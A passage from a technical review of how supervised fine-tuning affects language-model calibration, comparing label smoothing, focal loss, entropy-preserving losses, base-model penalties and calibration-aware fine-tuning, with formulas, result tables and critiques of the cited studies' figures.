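Other experiments support the idea that the teacher's extra information matters. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), a teacher that had seen the answer gave much lower probability to phrases such as "But wait", even in a solution that was about to go wrong. After training, the student wrote "wait" 2.54 times per thousand tokens instead of 3.85. Ordinary on-policy distillation, with a teacher that saw only the question, left such words about as common as before.

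*DOPD* (2026) gave extra information to the teacher, the student or both. When only one of them had it, performance improved briefly, then declined as entropy collapsed. *DAPD* (2026) kept the informed teacher but gave the student's side of the loss comparable information during training. This preserved performance and reduced what the paper calls "privilege illusion", confident predictions made without the information to support them.

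However, *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) found that words of doubt became more frequent during OPSD, another form of self-distillation with an informed teacher. They were also more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Kim and colleagues point out that the original OPSD method turns on long-reasoning mode for the teacher but not for the student. The student may therefore pick up a more hesitant style, which could explain the increase if *Teach Yourself Where to Look* used the same setup.

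*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) offers indirect support for changing the confidence target. It trained three students from the same model on the same kind of answers, but each learned to state confidence from a different source. One used estimates from a probe of the model's internal activations, another used the agreement among the model's samples, and the third used the model's own stated confidence. On trivia questions, training on the model's own stated confidence left the average distance between stated confidence and the probe's estimate almost unchanged. In one quarter of the questions, for example, it was 0.588 after training and 0.575 without it.

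No independent group appears to have repeated the calibration measurements in *The Illusion of Certainty* or published a reply to them. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review of models that carry out tasks in many steps, notes that none of the studies it covers tested whether on-policy distillation narrows the difference in calibration between teacher and student. For teachers that have seen the answer, the most informative test would be to train a well-calibrated model on varied mathematics problems and measure its accuracy and stated confidence on new ones.

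## Label smoothing during instruction tuning

Ordinary SFT pushes the probability of every training token towards 1, while label smoothing sets a lower target. It changes only the loss, so a developer can use it without a teacher model, an answer checker or repeated sampling.

### The smoothed loss and its minimum

With a vocabulary of $K$ tokens and a smoothing rate $\beta$, the target gives $1-\beta$ to the token $y$ in the training answer and spreads the remaining $\beta$ evenly over all $K$ tokens, including $y$. The loss at each position is

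$$L_{\mathrm{LS}} = -(1-\beta)\log p(y) - \frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(k).$$

On a single example, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the target. If $\beta = 0.1$ and there are four classes, the target gives the right class a probability of 0.925 and each other class 0.025. With 128,000 tokens, roughly the size of Llama 3's vocabulary, the right token gets 0.9000008 and every other token gets 0.0000008.

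Over many examples, let $\pi_k$ be the share of cases in which token $k$ comes next. The minimum is then at

$$p(k) = (1-\beta)\,\pi_k + \frac{\beta}{K}.$$

For questions whose training answers are 70% "yes" and 30% "no", a model with a large vocabulary minimizes the smoothed loss by giving 63% to "yes", 27% to "no", and a combined 10% to all other tokens. A model that already had the right probabilities could therefore lower its loss by moving away from them, so the smoothed loss is not a proper scoring rule. The ratio of "yes" to "no" stays at 7 to 3.

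Smoothing also gives training a stopping point, which log loss lacks. If the target token already has a probability of 0.95, a step with smoothing lowers its logit, because 0.95 is above the target of 0.9. At the minimum for a single example, the right token's logit is ahead of every other by

$$\ln\frac{1-\beta+\beta/K}{\beta/K} \approx 14.0$$

when $K$ is 128,000.

### Smoothing on three instruction datasets

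Huang and colleagues tested this in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* by fine-tuning three base language models on Alpaca, the Tülu 3 instruction data and OpenHermes, an open set of synthetic examples. The table compares MMLU results for ordinary SFT and for SFT with a smoothing rate of 0.1, with five worked examples before each question.

| Training data | Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, smoothed | ECE, ordinary | ECE, smoothed |
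|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Mistral-7B | 57.9% | 59.0% | 0.134 | 0.094 |
| Alpaca | Llama 3 8B | 63.8% | 63.6% | 0.113 | 0.073 |
| Alpaca | Gemma 2 2B | 52.8% | 53.2% | 0.343 | 0.125 |
| Tülu 3 | Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 60.3% | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| Tülu 3 | Llama 3 8B | 65.1% | 64.6% | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Tülu 3 | Gemma 2 2B | 53.3% | 53.1% | 0.341 | 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | Mistral-7B | 60.2% | 60.2% | 0.071 | 0.014 |
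| OpenHermes | Llama 3 8B | 65.4% | 64.6% | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| OpenHermes | Gemma 2 2B | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.353 | 0.016 |

Smoothing lowered ECE in all nine cases, from 0.171 to 0.044 on average, and changed accuracy by at most 1.1 points. It left the most miscalibration after training on Alpaca, the dataset that also did the most harm in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. ECE also fell on two other multiple-choice benchmarks. For Llama 3 8B trained on Tülu 3 data, it fell from 0.049 to 0.025 on HellaSwag and from 0.058 to 0.035 on ARC-Easy. (After Alpaca training, the printed HellaSwag results for Mistral and Gemma are identical in every digit, so at least one set is probably a copying error.)

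Gemma changed the most. If it was overconfident at every confidence level after ordinary SFT on Tülu 3 data, its mean confidence was about 87%. After label smoothing, its ECE was 0.020, so its mean confidence must have been between 51% and 55%.

The exact figures deserve some caution. Huang and colleagues also report a root-mean-square calibration error, which can't be smaller than ECE if both use the same bins. For Gemma after ordinary SFT on Tülu 3 data, it is 0.177, about half the ECE, so they must have calculated the two differently. They also searched over four learning rates for each model. If the smoothed and unsmoothed runs used different rates, that may explain part of the difference in calibration.

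Label smoothing can use a lot of memory, because the loss depends on the logits of all the tokens in the vocabulary. Memory-saving implementations of log loss often don't support smoothing. For 8,192 tokens of text and Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary, a standard implementation of the smoothed loss used 28,000 megabytes. Huang and colleagues wrote one that processes the vocabulary in blocks and uses 1,164 megabytes.

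### Languages absent from the tuning data

Huang and colleagues plot the calibration of their base models but don't print the values, so their table doesn't show whether smoothing preserves a base model's calibration. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, give base-model figures for translated questions. They replaced Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B and kept the other two models. The next table shows averages over the 42 languages of GlobalMMLU, which has four options per question.

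| Model | Training data | Accuracy: base / ordinary / smoothed | ECE: base / ordinary / smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | OpenHermes | 32.6% / 37.2% / 37.0% | 0.051 / 0.317 / 0.044 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Tülu 3 | 32.6% / 35.9% / 36.0% | 0.051 / 0.185 / 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B | OpenHermes | 35.4% / 37.2% / 37.4% | 0.041 / 0.053 / 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B | Tülu 3 | 35.4% / 39.1% / 39.4% | 0.041 / 0.066 / 0.046 |
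| Llama 3.1 8B | OpenHermes | 43.1% / 43.9% / 43.8% | 0.023 / 0.071 / 0.032 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tülu 3 | 43.1% / 44.0% / 44.1% | 0.023 / 0.073 / 0.038 |

Ordinary SFT raised ECE in every row, and label smoothing brought it back close to the base model's level. Gemma ended slightly below that level, and the other two models slightly above it.

The tuning data came from widely used languages, but the models also became more confident in languages that the data didn't contain. In Yoruba, for example, accuracy stayed the same after SFT while confidence rose. Smoothing reduced this overconfidence without any Yoruba training text.

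The multilingual study also used MMLU-ProX, which covers 29 languages and has up to ten options per question. Smoothing lowered ECE there too, but by less. Ordinary SFT lowered Mistral's ECE on this benchmark from 0.150 to 0.132 with OpenHermes and to 0.129 with Tülu 3, an exception to the paper's claim that instruction tuning worsens calibration.

Some of the MMLU-ProX figures are inconsistent. Base Llama 3.1 8B has an accuracy of 19.2% and an ECE of 0.143, so its mean confidence can't be above 33.5%. That requires an entropy of at least 1.58 bits, but the table lists 0.391. After tuning on OpenHermes, the Llama model trained with label smoothing was nine points more accurate than the one trained without it, which the paper doesn't explain. The GlobalMMLU results are more reliable.

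### Four letters among 128,000 tokens

The target used in label smoothing gives no direct reason to expect lower confidence on multiple-choice questions. The multilingual study computed each option's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the option is under the model, and normalised the results so that the options' probabilities add up to 1. The 2025 paper gives no formula for confidence and says only that its evaluation adapts the official MMLU code. If it also normalised over the options, the smoothed target should have left confidence almost unchanged.

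Suppose the right answer is "B" and the model matches the smoothed target exactly. It gives "B" a probability of 0.9000008 and "A", "C" and "D" 0.0000008 each. Among the four options, the confidence in "B" is

$$\frac{0.9000008}{0.9000008 + 3 \times 0.0000008} = 0.999997.$$

Nearly all of the 10% that smoothing redistributes goes to tokens that aren't options, which the normalisation then excludes. If the target had spread the 10% over the four letters alone, the confidence would have been 92.5%.

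The trained models' confidence was far below 99.9997%. Gemma's averaged about 53% after smoothed training on Tülu 3 data. Smoothing also had a large effect on the entropy over the answer options in GlobalMMLU, which is 2 bits when all four options are equally likely. Gemma's average was 1.787 bits as a base model, 0.949 after ordinary SFT on OpenHermes and 1.673 with smoothing.

An indirect effect on the overall size of the logits could explain this. Suppose a base model gives four options 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. If SFT doubles all its logits, the probabilities are squared and rescaled, and the first option rises to 86%, although the model has learned nothing about the question. In ordinary SFT, larger logits always reduce the loss a little on tokens that the model already predicts well. With smoothing, they stop reducing it once the right token is far enough ahead, so the logits may stay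 closer to their original size, including on prompts unlike the training data.

This would fit the Yoruba results, where the models became more confident without becoming more accurate. It would also explain why the smoothed models' ECE ended up near the base models'. But the option letters and question format are similar in all languages, so the rise in confidence could come from how the models handle that format.

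One could test the explanation by applying temperature scaling to the unsmoothed model and comparing its confidence in each answer with the smoothed model's. If the two were nearly the same, smoothing would mainly be changing the size of the logits. Temperature scaling would then be the easier remedy for multiple-choice questions, since it requires no retraining. Neither study reports this comparison.

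When writing its own answer, a model that matched the smoothed target exactly would give each token of its answer a probability of about 0.9, even if it was certain of the answer. The geometric mean of its token probabilities would therefore also be about 0.9. At temperature 1, the remaining 10% would make it pick a random token from the vocabulary about one time in ten, so only about 12% of its 20-token answers would contain no random token. Excluding unlikely tokens during sampling would remove most of these errors, but it would also change the sampling confidence. Both studies tested only multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how smoothing affects the calibration of written answers.

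### The argument from less varied features

Huang and colleagues attribute the miscalibration after SFT to a loss of variety in the model's features, the numbers in its last hidden layer. They rely on a theorem from research on vision-language models, which limits a model's squared calibration error on unfamiliar data. In simplified form, it states that

$$\text{error on unfamiliar data} \;\le\; \text{error on familiar data} + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}} + \text{other terms}.$$

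Here $d$ is the number of features and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the covariance matrix of the normalised features. If two features nearly always rise and fall together, $\sigma_{\min}$ is close to zero and the limit is very loose. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning made features less varied, and conclude that SFT can damage calibration.

The theorem assumes that the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. It also assumes that every pair of features follows a two-dimensional normal distribution, and that each feature has the same distribution in familiar and unfamiliar data. Language models need not meet any of these conditions. They turn features into probabilities with a softmax, which isn't such a sum, and instruction data and exam questions may well produce different features.

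Even if the assumptions held, the limit would be too loose to explain anything. Normalised features have a variance of 1, so $\sigma_{\min}$ can't exceed 1 and $d/\sigma_{\min}$ is at least $d$. For Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 features, the limit is therefore at least 2,304. The squared distance between two probability distributions is never more than 2, so every model satisfies the limit, however badly calibrated it is.

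There is also evidence against the claim that SFT reduces variety. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured the effective rank of a model's features. If $s_i$ is the share of the total variance that lies along direction $i$, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i s_i \ln s_i\Bigr).$$

Four directions with equal shares of the variance have an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 70% of the variance and the other three have 10% each, the effective rank is about 2.6.

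In Tülu 3.1, built on Llama 3.1 8B, effective rank rose steadily during SFT and again during DPO, then fell during reinforcement learning. In the closely related Tülu 3, the percentage of highly confident answers that were wrong rose at all three stages, so variety and calibration don't seem to move together. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational, and the theorem concerns $\sigma_{\min}$, which could fall while effective rank rises. Still, a general loss of variety can't explain why SFT harms calibration in a model whose features became more varied.

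Huang and colleagues also argue that label smoothing keeps features varied. They show that, under an independence assumption, smoothing is equivalent to estimating the token probabilities with a prior that favours no token. They cite a result that such estimates can separate normally distributed samples better. They did not compare the features of smoothed and unsmoothed models, so this part of the explanation is untested.

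### Large vocabularies and small hidden layers

Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same data and found that smoothing clearly helped the largest model but helped the other two much less. They suggest that a small model with a large vocabulary can't become very confident, so smoothing has little overconfidence to correct.

A language model computes its logits by multiplying a vector of $D$ features by a matrix. If the size of the features and the matrix is limited, so is the length of the vector of logits. Huang and colleagues prove that it can't exceed $\rho\sqrt{D}$, where $\rho$ combines the two limits. The model is most certain when one token's logit is well ahead and all the others are equal. With a large vocabulary, that token's probability is then at most about

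$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-\rho\sqrt{D}}}.$$

A larger vocabulary lowers this maximum, and more features raise it. To give one token a probability of 0.9, its lead in logits must be 12.6 with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 14.7 with 256,000, so an eightfold increase in vocabulary adds only about 2. Halving the number of features reduces the largest possible lead by 29%. With 2,048 features and 128,000 tokens, the limit would keep the top probability below 0.9 only if $\rho$ were under about 0.31. The argument therefore needs measured values of $\rho$ for the models, but Huang and colleagues report none.

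Gemma 2 2B had the highest ECE after ordinary SFT and improved the most with smoothing, even though it should be among the models least able to become overconfident, with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and only 2,304 features. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to soft-capping, which smoothly squeezes logits into a fixed range. They argue that it lowers the minimum entropy, as a temperature below 1 would. With fixed weights, though, soft-capping makes logits smaller, which flattens the distribution. It could increase confidence only indirectly, for example if the model learned larger raw logits to make up for the cap.

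They contrast this model with the earlier Gemma 2B, where smoothing made less difference than in Llama 3.2 1B. This fits the idea that vocabulary size matters, but the models also differ in other ways.

The limit also applies to the whole vocabulary, while MMLU compares only four answer letters. A letter whose logit is 5 higher than the other three gets 98% of the probability among the options, whatever the size of the vocabulary. A small model could therefore be very overconfident on MMLU and still spread much of its probability over other tokens. A simpler explanation is that smoothing helps most where SFT has made a model most overconfident, which would also explain the Gemma 2 results. It doesn't explain why SFT makes some small models so much more overconfident than others.

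### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) found that smoothing makes this separation worse. In selective classification, a model rejects the predictions it is least sure of, and researchers measure the error rate among the rest. Xia and colleagues trained image classifiers on ImageNet and models that label each pixel of a street scene, varying only the smoothing rate between runs. Smoothing sometimes improved overall accuracy slightly, but it consistently made selective classification worse, and higher smoothing rates made it worse still. With an allowed error rate of only 1% on ImageNet, all the smoothed models had to reject nearly every image.

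At the exact minimum of the smoothed loss, this wouldn't happen, because every probability shrinks by the same rule and the order stays the same. But a model doesn't fit all kinds of examples equally well. Suppose the model's top class is right with probability $\pi$. Compared with log loss, smoothing reduces the average upward push on that class's logit by

$$\beta\left(\pi - \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

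With $\beta = 0.1$ and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the reduction is about 0.095 for a prediction that is right 95% of the time and 0.040 for one that is right 40% of the time. Smoothing therefore holds back the logits of predictions that are likely to be right more than those of predictions that are likely to be wrong, which can leave a wrong prediction with more confidence than a right one. Xia and colleagues recovered the lost performance by normalising the logits after training.

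Their main experiments used images, and language models may behave differently. But the same formula applies to SFT, and smoothing could damage the useful rankings in chat models' probabilities. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* reports that the option probabilities of 15 chat models were consistently miscalibrated. Among models that did well on the questions, wrong answers still had lower probabilities than right ones. Neither of the studies that used smoothing in instruction tuning reports AUROC or the Brier score, which would reveal this damage.

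### Smoothed models as teachers

Smoothing may also make a model less useful as a teacher for soft-label distillation. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) found that teachers trained with smoothing produced less accurate students, even when smoothing had made the teachers more accurate. A teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes normally show which of them resemble the right one. For example, a picture of a dog might get 5% for "wolf" and almost nothing for "lorry". Smoothing pulls these probabilities towards the same value, so the student loses that information.

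Shen and colleagues (2021) disagree in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*. In their experiments, smoothed teachers helped prevent overfitting. The students had higher training loss but similar or better validation accuracy. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) argues that distillation from a smoothed teacher is ineffective at higher temperatures.

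This dispute is about the students' accuracy. Calibration could suffer because a student that matches the smoothed teacher's whole distribution would learn, like the teacher, to reserve 10% for tokens that never occur in the training answers. On the "yes" and "no" questions, it would learn 63% and 27% instead of 70% and 30%, which would make it underconfident if the original frequencies were right.

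## Focal loss and other changes to the training objective

Label smoothing gives every training token the same lower target. Focal loss keeps the target at 1 but pushes less on tokens the model already predicts well. If $p$ is the model's probability for the token in the training answer, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{focal}} = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p,$$

where $\gamma \ge 0$ sets the strength of the effect and $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary log loss. With $\gamma = 2$, the factor in front of the logarithm is 0.81 for a token at 0.1 but only 0.01 for a token at 0.9. Researchers introduced the loss in 2017 for detecting objects in images, and Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, proposed it as a way to improve calibration.

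### The link to entropy

Mukhoti and colleagues show that focal loss acts partly as a reward for entropy. For $\gamma \ge 1$, $(1-p)^\gamma$ is never smaller than $1-\gamma p$, so

$$L_{\mathrm{focal}} \;\ge\; -\log p \;-\; \gamma\,(-p\log p).$$

The first term is log loss, and $-p\log p$ is the training token's contribution to the entropy of the model's distribution. Reducing the right-hand side therefore means fitting the token while keeping some entropy.

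This doesn't remove the incentive to memorise. On a single example, the focal loss still reaches its minimum at $p = 1$. What changes is the speed, because each training step is the log-loss step multiplied by

$$g(p,\gamma) = (1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma p(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p.$$

With $\gamma = 2$, this factor is 1.22 at $p = 0.1$, 0.60 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.03 at $p = 0.9$, so training on a token almost stops once the model predicts it well. If $\gamma$ is too large, training on the token stops too early. When $\gamma$ is 7 or more, the factor is already close to zero at a token probability of about 0.5.

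Mukhoti and colleagues tracked an image classifier through training to see what focal loss prevents. With log loss, the loss on test images began to rise late in training. The whole rise came from misclassified images, as the network grew more confident in its wrong answers. Its last-layer weights also grew larger than those of networks trained with focal loss, which fits the idea that ordinary training inflates the logits after the model has learned the right answers.

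### Why the minimum lies below the true probability

Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, one of which occurs 90% of the time. If the model gives that outcome a probability of $q$, the expected loss with $\gamma = 2$ is

$$-0.9\,(1-q)^2\ln q \;-\; 0.1\,q^2\ln(1-q).$$

The expected loss is 0.187 at $q = 0.9$ and 0.173 at $q = 0.5$, with a minimum of 0.088 at $q = 0.69$. At $q = 0.9$, the factor for the rare outcome is 81 times the factor for the common one, so the model can lower its loss by giving the rare outcome more probability.

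*On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proves that focal loss is not strictly proper for any positive $\gamma$, and that minimizing it can make a model overestimate probabilities as well as underestimate them. With a large vocabulary, the model can overestimate even the most likely token's probability. If one token has a true probability of 8.4% and 900 others share the rest equally, a model minimizes the loss with $\gamma = 2$ by giving the first token 10%.

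The distortion would also affect soft-label distillation. If there were only two possible tokens, a student trained with focal loss to match a teacher's probability of 0.9 would learn 0.69. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, caution that their analysis of focal loss applies only when the target is a single token, so the use of focal loss in distillation is doubtful.

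### Correcting an overfitted model

In *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, Komisarenko and Kull (2024) explain how focal loss can still improve calibration. They prove that focal loss is equivalent to a proper loss applied after a fixed step that raises the model's confidence. The model's output before that step is therefore underconfident on the training data. Overfitting makes models overconfident on new data, and this underconfidence can offset that effect.

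With two outcomes, Komisarenko and Kull find that focal loss has almost the same effect as dividing the logits by $0.95\gamma + 0.85$, which is 2.75 when $\gamma = 2$. Networks trained with log loss often need a temperature between 1.5 and 3 for calibration, so focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ corrects by about the right amount only for models that overfit a lot. The table continues the example with a true probability of 0.9 and assumes that overfitting multiplies the log odds by a constant.

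| Growth of the log odds | Confidence with log loss | Confidence with focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 times | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| 2.7 times | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 4 times | 1.00 | 0.96 |

In nine tests with image classifiers, Mukhoti and colleagues found that focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ lowered the average ECE from 0.116 to 0.031, compared with 0.070 for label smoothing. Focal loss did less well on two text tasks, for which they trained small networks from scratch.

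| Task | Loss | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting newsgroup posts by topic | Log loss | 73.3% | 0.179 |
| | Label smoothing | 74.0% | 0.048 |
| | Focal loss | 70.7% | 0.087 |
| Judging the sentiment of film reviews | Log loss | 87.2% | 0.074 |
| | Label smoothing | 86.8% | 0.048 |
| | Focal loss | 87.8% | 0.161 |

On the film reviews, focal loss more than doubled the ECE. The resulting model was underconfident, since the best temperature for correcting it was 0.5, which sharpens its probabilities. If it was underconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence was about 72%.

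### Tests on language models

There is less evidence for fine-tuned language models, and it is older. *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) compared five losses for fine-tuning BERT on three classification tasks. Focal loss and label smoothing gave better calibration than log loss. The study recommends focal loss because its ECE was competitively low on all three tasks, on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

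No published comparison of focal loss with log loss appears to report the ECE of a current generative model after SFT. Klypa and Cherednichenko used focal loss for SFT on models such as Llama 3.1 8B, but they aimed to make the output more varied. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) used focal loss to train a model that estimates whether another model's answer is right.

The closest recent evidence comes from CogCalib, a method that Wang and colleagues built on their finding that known examples make a model overconfident. Like focal loss, it restrains training where the model already does well, but it works on whole examples. If the log loss on an example is below a threshold $t$, CogCalib treats it as known and adds a second term:

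$$L = L_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \alpha\, L_{\mathrm{cal}} \quad \text{if } L_{\mathrm{SFT}} \le t, \qquad L = L_{\mathrm{SFT}} \quad \text{otherwise}.$$

In CogCalib, the term $L_{\mathrm{cal}}$ can be label smoothing or a penalty on low entropy. The threshold has to change as the model learns, so CogCalib resets it during training using a separate set of questions with known answers. For Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice tasks, CogCalib reduced ECE by 65% on average compared with ordinary SFT and by 56% compared with temperature scaling, while maintaining accuracy.

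Changing the loss on known examples was also more reliable than deleting them. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of the known examples, ECE improved on one set of science questions (ARC-Challenge) and got worse on another (OpenBookQA).

### SFT that preserves entropy

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, object to log loss because it treats every alternative to the training answer as wrong. If an example continues "I like" with "coffee", training also lowers the probability of "tea", which would have been just as good. Their method, GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximization), uses the loss

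$$L_{\mathrm{GEM}} = -\log p(y) + \sum_k \tilde{p}(k)\log p(k), \qquad \tilde{p}(k) \propto p(k)^{1/\beta},$$

where $y$ is the training token and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. The distribution $\tilde p$ is a sharpened copy of the model's own, which each training step treats as fixed. A step takes probability mainly from the strongest rivals of the training token and leaves unlikely tokens nearly alone. It also weakens as the training token pulls ahead. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the first is the training token, log loss raises its logit in proportion to 0.1, and GEM with $\beta = 0.7$ in proportion to 0.04.

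GEM isn't a proper scoring rule either. It is minimized by the true probabilities raised to the power $\beta$ and rescaled to sum to 1, so with two possible outcomes and $\beta = 0.7$, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.82. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM has the same gradient as log loss computed on the model's sharpened distribution. After unlimited training, a GEM model would therefore match a model trained with log loss whose logits are divided by 1.43 (1/0.7). They argue that SFT stops long before this point, so the two methods produce different models in practice.

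Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for three epochs on UltraFeedback, a set of answers written by GPT-4 and other models. The entropy of the model's output was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with log loss. On a set of programming problems, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts passed was 75.5% with log loss and 82.5% with GEM, while the success rate for direct answers was about the same (32.6% and 32.7%). Average accuracy on six general benchmarks fell by 0.3 points during fine-tuning with GEM and by 1.5 points with log loss.

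These results show that the model kept more alternatives without losing quality. Li and colleagues' main experiments don't measure calibration. If ordinary SFT had left a model calibrated, GEM would make it underconfident.

### Staying close to the base model

Focal loss, GEM and label smoothing all move a model away from the right probabilities if it already has them. A penalty for departing from a well-calibrated base model does not. Let $b_k$ be the base model's probability for token $k$ and $\pi_k$ the frequency of that token in the training answers. If the loss is log loss plus $\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b \,\|\, p)$, the minimum lies at

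$$p(k) = \frac{\pi_k + \lambda b_k}{1+\lambda}.$$

When $\pi_k$ and $b_k$ are both 0.9, the result is 0.9 for any $\lambda$. The penalty matters only when they differ, for instance because the model is memorising a single answer. But it also preserves some of the starting model's error. If an overconfident chat model starts at 0.99 where 0.9 would be right, training with $\lambda = 1$ leads to 0.945. Kaplan and colleagues used a penalty of this kind to prevent forgetting.

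An older approach protects the model's internal features instead of its output. He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, worked with models that learn in pretraining to fill in masked words. These models were well calibrated at that task, even on unfamiliar kinds of text, but became overconfident when fine-tuned as classifiers. He and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. Their remedy is to keep training the model to predict words alongside the new task:

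$$L = L_{\mathrm{task}} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{LM}}.$$

On three language-understanding tasks, this gave the lowest ECE of the methods they compared, on both familiar and unfamiliar data, with competitive accuracy.

The result is stronger evidence that preserving pretrained features improves calibration than that forgetting causes miscalibration. The pretrained model never produced confidences for the classifier's labels, so it can't have forgotten how to calibrate them. Preserving the features may instead help by making overfitting harder. Forgetting is a more plausible explanation for generative models, because SFT changes the same next-token probabilities that pretraining calibrated. *BaseCal* (2026) builds on this by using signals from the base model to correct a post-trained model's confidence, without needing labelled questions.

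### Repairing a preference-tuned model

The methods above try to prevent damage to calibration during SFT. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, instead use SFT to repair damage from preference optimization. They argue that RLHF and DPO teach a model to favour the preferred answer more strongly than human raters do, and that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that answer is correct.

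They tested four released chat models, three of which had been trained with DPO. They list the fourth, Vicuna, as an RLHF model, although its developers trained it by SFT on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. The researchers trained each model for five epochs, using a form of LoRA, on 3,000 questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and a set of medical exam questions, then tested it on 2,000 other questions from the same sources. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter among the four options.

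Calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) is simpler than its name suggests. The loss is the ordinary log loss on the correct letter,

$$L_{\mathrm{CFT}} = -\log p(y \mid x),$$

because adding an explicit penalty for calibration error made little difference. A second method, regularized CFT (RCFT), also trains the model to predict the text of the question, and includes the penalty.

| Model | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CFT | ECE, RCFT | Accuracy before | Accuracy, CFT | Accuracy, RCFT |
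|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tülu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62.3% | 64.1% | 83.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43.4% | 44.8% | 60.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62.1% | 66.1% | 85.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63.3% | 65.1% | 83.0% |

CFT lowered ECE by between 65% and 88% and slightly raised accuracy. Label smoothing on the same task left ECE between 0.10 and 0.19. The models' general answers stayed about as good as before, according to a GPT-4 judge. The improvement in calibration is consistent with the results of the Qwen3 experiments on task labels.

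Temperature scaling is closer to CFT than it appears from the table. On ARC-Challenge questions, which the models had not trained on, CFT had a much lower ECE for OLMo 2 and Mistral, but temperature scaling was slightly better for the other two models. Xiao and colleagues also report a classwise ECE, which covers the probabilities of all four answer letters instead of only the chosen one. By that measure, temperature scaling beat CFT for every model on the original question sets.

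### The two regimes

To explain why RCFT is more accurate but less well calibrated than CFT, Xiao and colleagues define $a^*$ as the highest accuracy that a model can reach with an ECE of zero. Models with an accuracy up to $a^*$ are in the calibratable regime, where training can remove calibration error without reducing accuracy. Models above $a^*$ are in the non-calibratable regime, where some calibration error must remain. They bound the ECE of a well-trained model with accuracy $a$ by $2\,|a - a^*|$. If $a^*$ is 60%, a model with 50% accuracy can be perfectly calibrated, while a well-trained model with 70% accuracy will have an ECE above zero but no higher than 0.2.

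On this account, fine-tuning improves both accuracy and calibration until the model reaches $a^*$, after which any further gain in accuracy worsens calibration. Xiao and colleagues leave locating $a^*$ for a given model as an open problem.

The second regime follows from the definition of $a^*$, so it isn't evidence of a real trade-off. A model with 70% accuracy could always give its chosen letter 70% and each of the other three 10%, and its ECE would be zero if its errors were spread evenly over the letters. The bounds assume that a model can represent any set of probabilities. Under that assumption, this kind of correction is possible at any accuracy above chance, so the second regime is empty. If there is a trade-off, it must come from limits on what training can achieve in practice.

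Overfitting is a likely cause. When the loss included the question text but no penalty, accuracy reached 90% but calibration was poor. RCFT's penalty groups training questions by the model's confidence, measures the accuracy of each group and pulls confidence towards it. If answers given with about 95% confidence are right 80% of the time, the target becomes 80%. But as the model memorises the training questions, its accuracy on them approaches 100%, so the penalty no longer keeps it from being nearly certain, even on new questions. When trained on the penalty alone, the model fell to random guessing, with 25% accuracy and an ECE near zero.

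RCFT raised accuracy by 17 to 23 points on the original question sets, but on ARC-Challenge the RCFT models were no more accurate than the CFT models, apart from a 0.1-point difference for OLMo 2. The larger gain on the original sets may be due to closely related questions in the training and test sets. A developer could also train for accuracy and then apply temperature scaling, which leaves accuracy unchanged. If that removed most of the remaining calibration error, there would be little trade-off between accuracy and calibration.

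### What each method needs

The table compares the methods. Its second column gives the predicted probability that minimizes each loss when one of two outcomes has a true probability of 0.9.

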